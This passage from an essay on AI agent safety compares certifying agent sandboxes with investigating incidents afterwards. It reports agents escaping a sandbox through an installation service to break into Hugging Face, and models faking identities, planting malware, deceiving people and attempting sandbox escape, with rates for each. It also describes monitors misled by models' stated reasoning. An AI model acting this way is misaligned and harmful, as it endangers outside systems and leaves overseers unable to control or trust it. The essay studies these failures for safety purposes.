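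This works for a shop, but a delay helps only if someone notices the problem during the delay. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so a one-day hold would have expired long before then. Human approval also gets harder as runs get longer, because someone approving hundreds of actions will probably stop reading them carefully.

Part of the argument still holds after this reply. "Every payment waits a day" is a rule about every run, so the shop has to show in advance that no payment can skip the wait. That requires a much smaller certificate than one covering everything the agent might do.

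### Routes that the designers left out

Critics of certification can accept that some harms are irreversible and still doubt that a certificate will prevent them:

1. A certificate covers only the rules that someone has written and the routes that the system model includes.
2. For open-ended tasks, nobody can write a rule for everything that matters.
3. More capable agents find more of the routes that the designers left out.
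4. Certificates will therefore cover less and less of the harm that agents could do.

The second premise is plausible for many of the jobs companies now give agents. Suppose the shop tells an agent to fix whatever is slowing down its website. A rule against deleting customer records is easy to write, but a rule against making the website worse is harder, because a change can speed up one page and confuse half the customers. Even when people agree on what a rule should mean, the translation errors described earlier can change its meaning.

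The July break-in supports the third premise. OpenAI had given its test agents a service for installing software so that they wouldn't need the internet, and the agents used that service to get online.

Defenders of certification can answer that a good envelope allows only the actions it lists. An agent that can act only through five tools can't use a sixth, however capable it is. Its abilities then matter only if the envelope has a flaw, and the envelope is ordinary software, which is much easier to verify than an LLM.

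A useful agent needs openings in its sandbox. The website agent has to run programs and install software, and OpenAI's sandbox had an opening for the same reason. Each opening adds something the analyst must describe correctly. The argument against certification is therefore weak for the refund agent but strong for an agent with a general-purpose computer.

Companies have some choice about which kind of agent they use. The shop could let the website agent change anything in a copy of the site that has no customer data or outside connection. A separate tool would then publish the changes, but only if they left the payment and login pages alone. The shop could certify this tool without knowing how the agent works. It still couldn't certify that the new website was better, so it would need tests and staff to judge that.

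### Longer runs and less reliable reasons

The case against relying on explanation also starts from growing capabilities:

1. As runs get longer, finding a cause by restarting the agent gets more expensive.
2. Investigators can save work by reading the agent's stated reasons, but these become less reliable as agents improve.
3. Investigators will therefore have to choose between explanations that they can't afford and explanations that they can't trust.

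Results from Anthropic's monitor for finished runs give the second premise some support. The monitor had treated Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation as true, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the model's reasoning, leaving only the instructions, tool calls and results.

But in the research model's run, the monitor caught the incident only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. When given just the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged nothing. Removing all stated reasons would therefore fix the earlier failure but make the monitor miss this incident. An operator could run the monitor both ways and investigate if either version raises an alarm, at about twice the cost.

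There is also little evidence that stated reasons steadily get worse as models improve. Anthropic built 12 scenarios that tempt a model to explain away inconvenient evidence, and ran each one five times. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, most of its models from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. The later models may still be better at recognising a test, but these results don't show the trend that the argument depends on. Investigators have reason to worry even without that trend, because one capable model that gives unreliable reasons can do serious harm, and nobody can tell from the reasons alone which model that is.

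The best reply is that restarts, which don't rely on the model's honesty, don't have to cover every step. Restarting Mythos 5 from a few chosen points kept both investigations practical, although a cause elsewhere in the run could have been missed.

The reply leaves out how long an investigation takes. UK AISI published its explanation of the July incident in October. On METR's trend, time horizons grow by almost 80% in three months, and by October Anthropic already had a newer model, Mythos 5.1. So investigators may finish explaining a model around the time companies stop using it.

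### Whether an explanation carries over to the next model

Anthropic tested this by replaying its incident transcripts with nine models. The researchers stopped three transcripts just before the original model did something harmful and gave each of the nine models one turn. These are the approximate shares of replays in which four of the models didn't go ahead, with the original model in the first row:

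| Model | Mythos 5's transcript | Research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 25% | 48% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Opus 5 never went ahead on Mythos 5's transcript but almost always did on the research model's. Opus 4.6, an older model, held back in about 85% of replays of the research model's transcript. In the longer replays from the point where the research model had recognised a real company, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14%, the research model stopped in 5.5%, and Opus 5 never stopped.

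The edited transcripts showed that the three incidents had different causes, so a model can improve on one and not on another. A company that tested Opus 5 only on the transcript of its worst incident would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

Replays are also limited as forecasts because each model had to continue from another model's actions, which it might never have taken itself. Anthropic therefore also built simulated scenarios that each model played from the beginning. One was a hacking exercise that couldn't be solved within its permitted scope. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like fake an identity, plant malicious software, deceive a person or break into an outsider's system. In another, models got ordinary programming tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

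| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in a programming task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both scenarios, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With 150 runs per model, the gap between 31% and 33% is too small to be meaningful. Mythos 5 looks like an unusually bad model rather than part of a steady trend, so its failure rate would have been a poor forecast for later models.

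The percentages are also hard to apply to real use. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. The newer models did severe harm only in runs where they described the environment as fake, which it was. Mythos 5 was less consistent, and in 24% of its severely harmful runs it treated the systems as real but the people or companies it met as bots or actors.

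A third scenario copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the released models, including Mythos 5, carried out the attack, so anyone who used only this scenario would have cleared Mythos 5. A version of Opus 4.8 did carry it out, in 38% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately trained that version in ways that encourage models to exploit flaws in how their tasks are scored.

These results suggest that the numbers in an explanation rarely carry over from one model or version to another. For example, a finding that a sentence raised the chance of an unchecked refund from 0.1% to 3% describes one version of one model. The next version may be unaffected by that sentence or affected by a different one.

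Knowledge of what to test does carry over. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning that Mythos 5 might behave this badly. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a real and a simulated environment and had no permitted solution. After the incidents, Anthropic knew that this combination was dangerous and added the new scenarios to its standard tests. The shop could likewise try many versions of the message about a colleague on each new model before customers send similar messages.

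An explanation can also carry over to more capable agents if it identifies a cause in training. Restarts can't reveal such a cause, but Anthropic had some other evidence from training two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and earned a reward only for accepting this. The other, trained without these tasks, did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found this second version more usable, so Anthropic released it.

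Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers resumed training from a midway point with a wider set of these tasks. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. A developer that trains its next model in a similar way can use this finding, but a shop that rents the model can only pass on its evidence and strengthen its own envelope.

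### What AI adds to proofs and investigations

More capable AI also makes some of this work faster. In October 2026, Axiom Math published a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. In September, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher's direction.

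Nobody needs to read all 43.1 million lines of the proof. As Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, has checked every logical step, so a sceptic has to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it. The same applies to certificates. In Metere's design, the software that runs an agent rechecks each skill's proof at startup, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a competitor or an untrustworthy AI wrote it. The checker needs strong protection, because an agent that wanted a false certificate would look for a flaw there.

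If agents can write proofs on this scale, the work of proving should soon stop being the main obstacle for an envelope, which is tiny by comparison. A company could change its refund tool in the morning and have a new proof the same day. A failed proof could also reveal an unstated assumption, such as a database lock that everyone took for granted in a payment system. The errors Axiom found in the published mathematics also included missing conditions, and 34 departures from the record were serious enough to need special attention.

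Mathematicians had agreed on what the classification theorem said long before any agent tried to prove it, but nobody has agreed on what a refund agent must never do, let alone an agent with a general-purpose computer. Lean would accept a proof about the wrong refund limit as readily as one about the right limit. A proof about a refund agent can also stop applying, for example if the payment company starts processing requests twice, whereas finite groups don't change.

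Choosing a rule or a test takes judgment, and AI is weaker at this than at work that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are early results on a small part of the problem and may not last, but for now they suggest that AI will speed up proofs sooner than it improves the rules that the proofs are about.

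AI has also removed much of the labour of investigation. No staff could have read the millions of transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic. However, nothing checks a verdict on a transcript the way Lean's kernel checks a proof, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't check all of their language-model graders' verdicts by hand. Comparing experiments helps correct for a grader that is too strict or too lenient, but only if it makes the same mistakes in both. The Opus 4.8 monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning made a different mistake on the research model.

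Planting known failures among the transcripts tests an AI reader only on kinds of failure someone has thought of. Restarts are easier to check when the outcome is a recorded action, such as a payment, because ordinary code can count it.

As AI improves, proofs will probably become easy to produce before operators can get explanations they trust as much. Operators will still need explanations to find out what to prove. If an investigation shows that agents can bypass a refund tool, other agents might repair the tool and prove the new version correct within days, but someone first has to notice the missing money and decide what the new rule should forbid.
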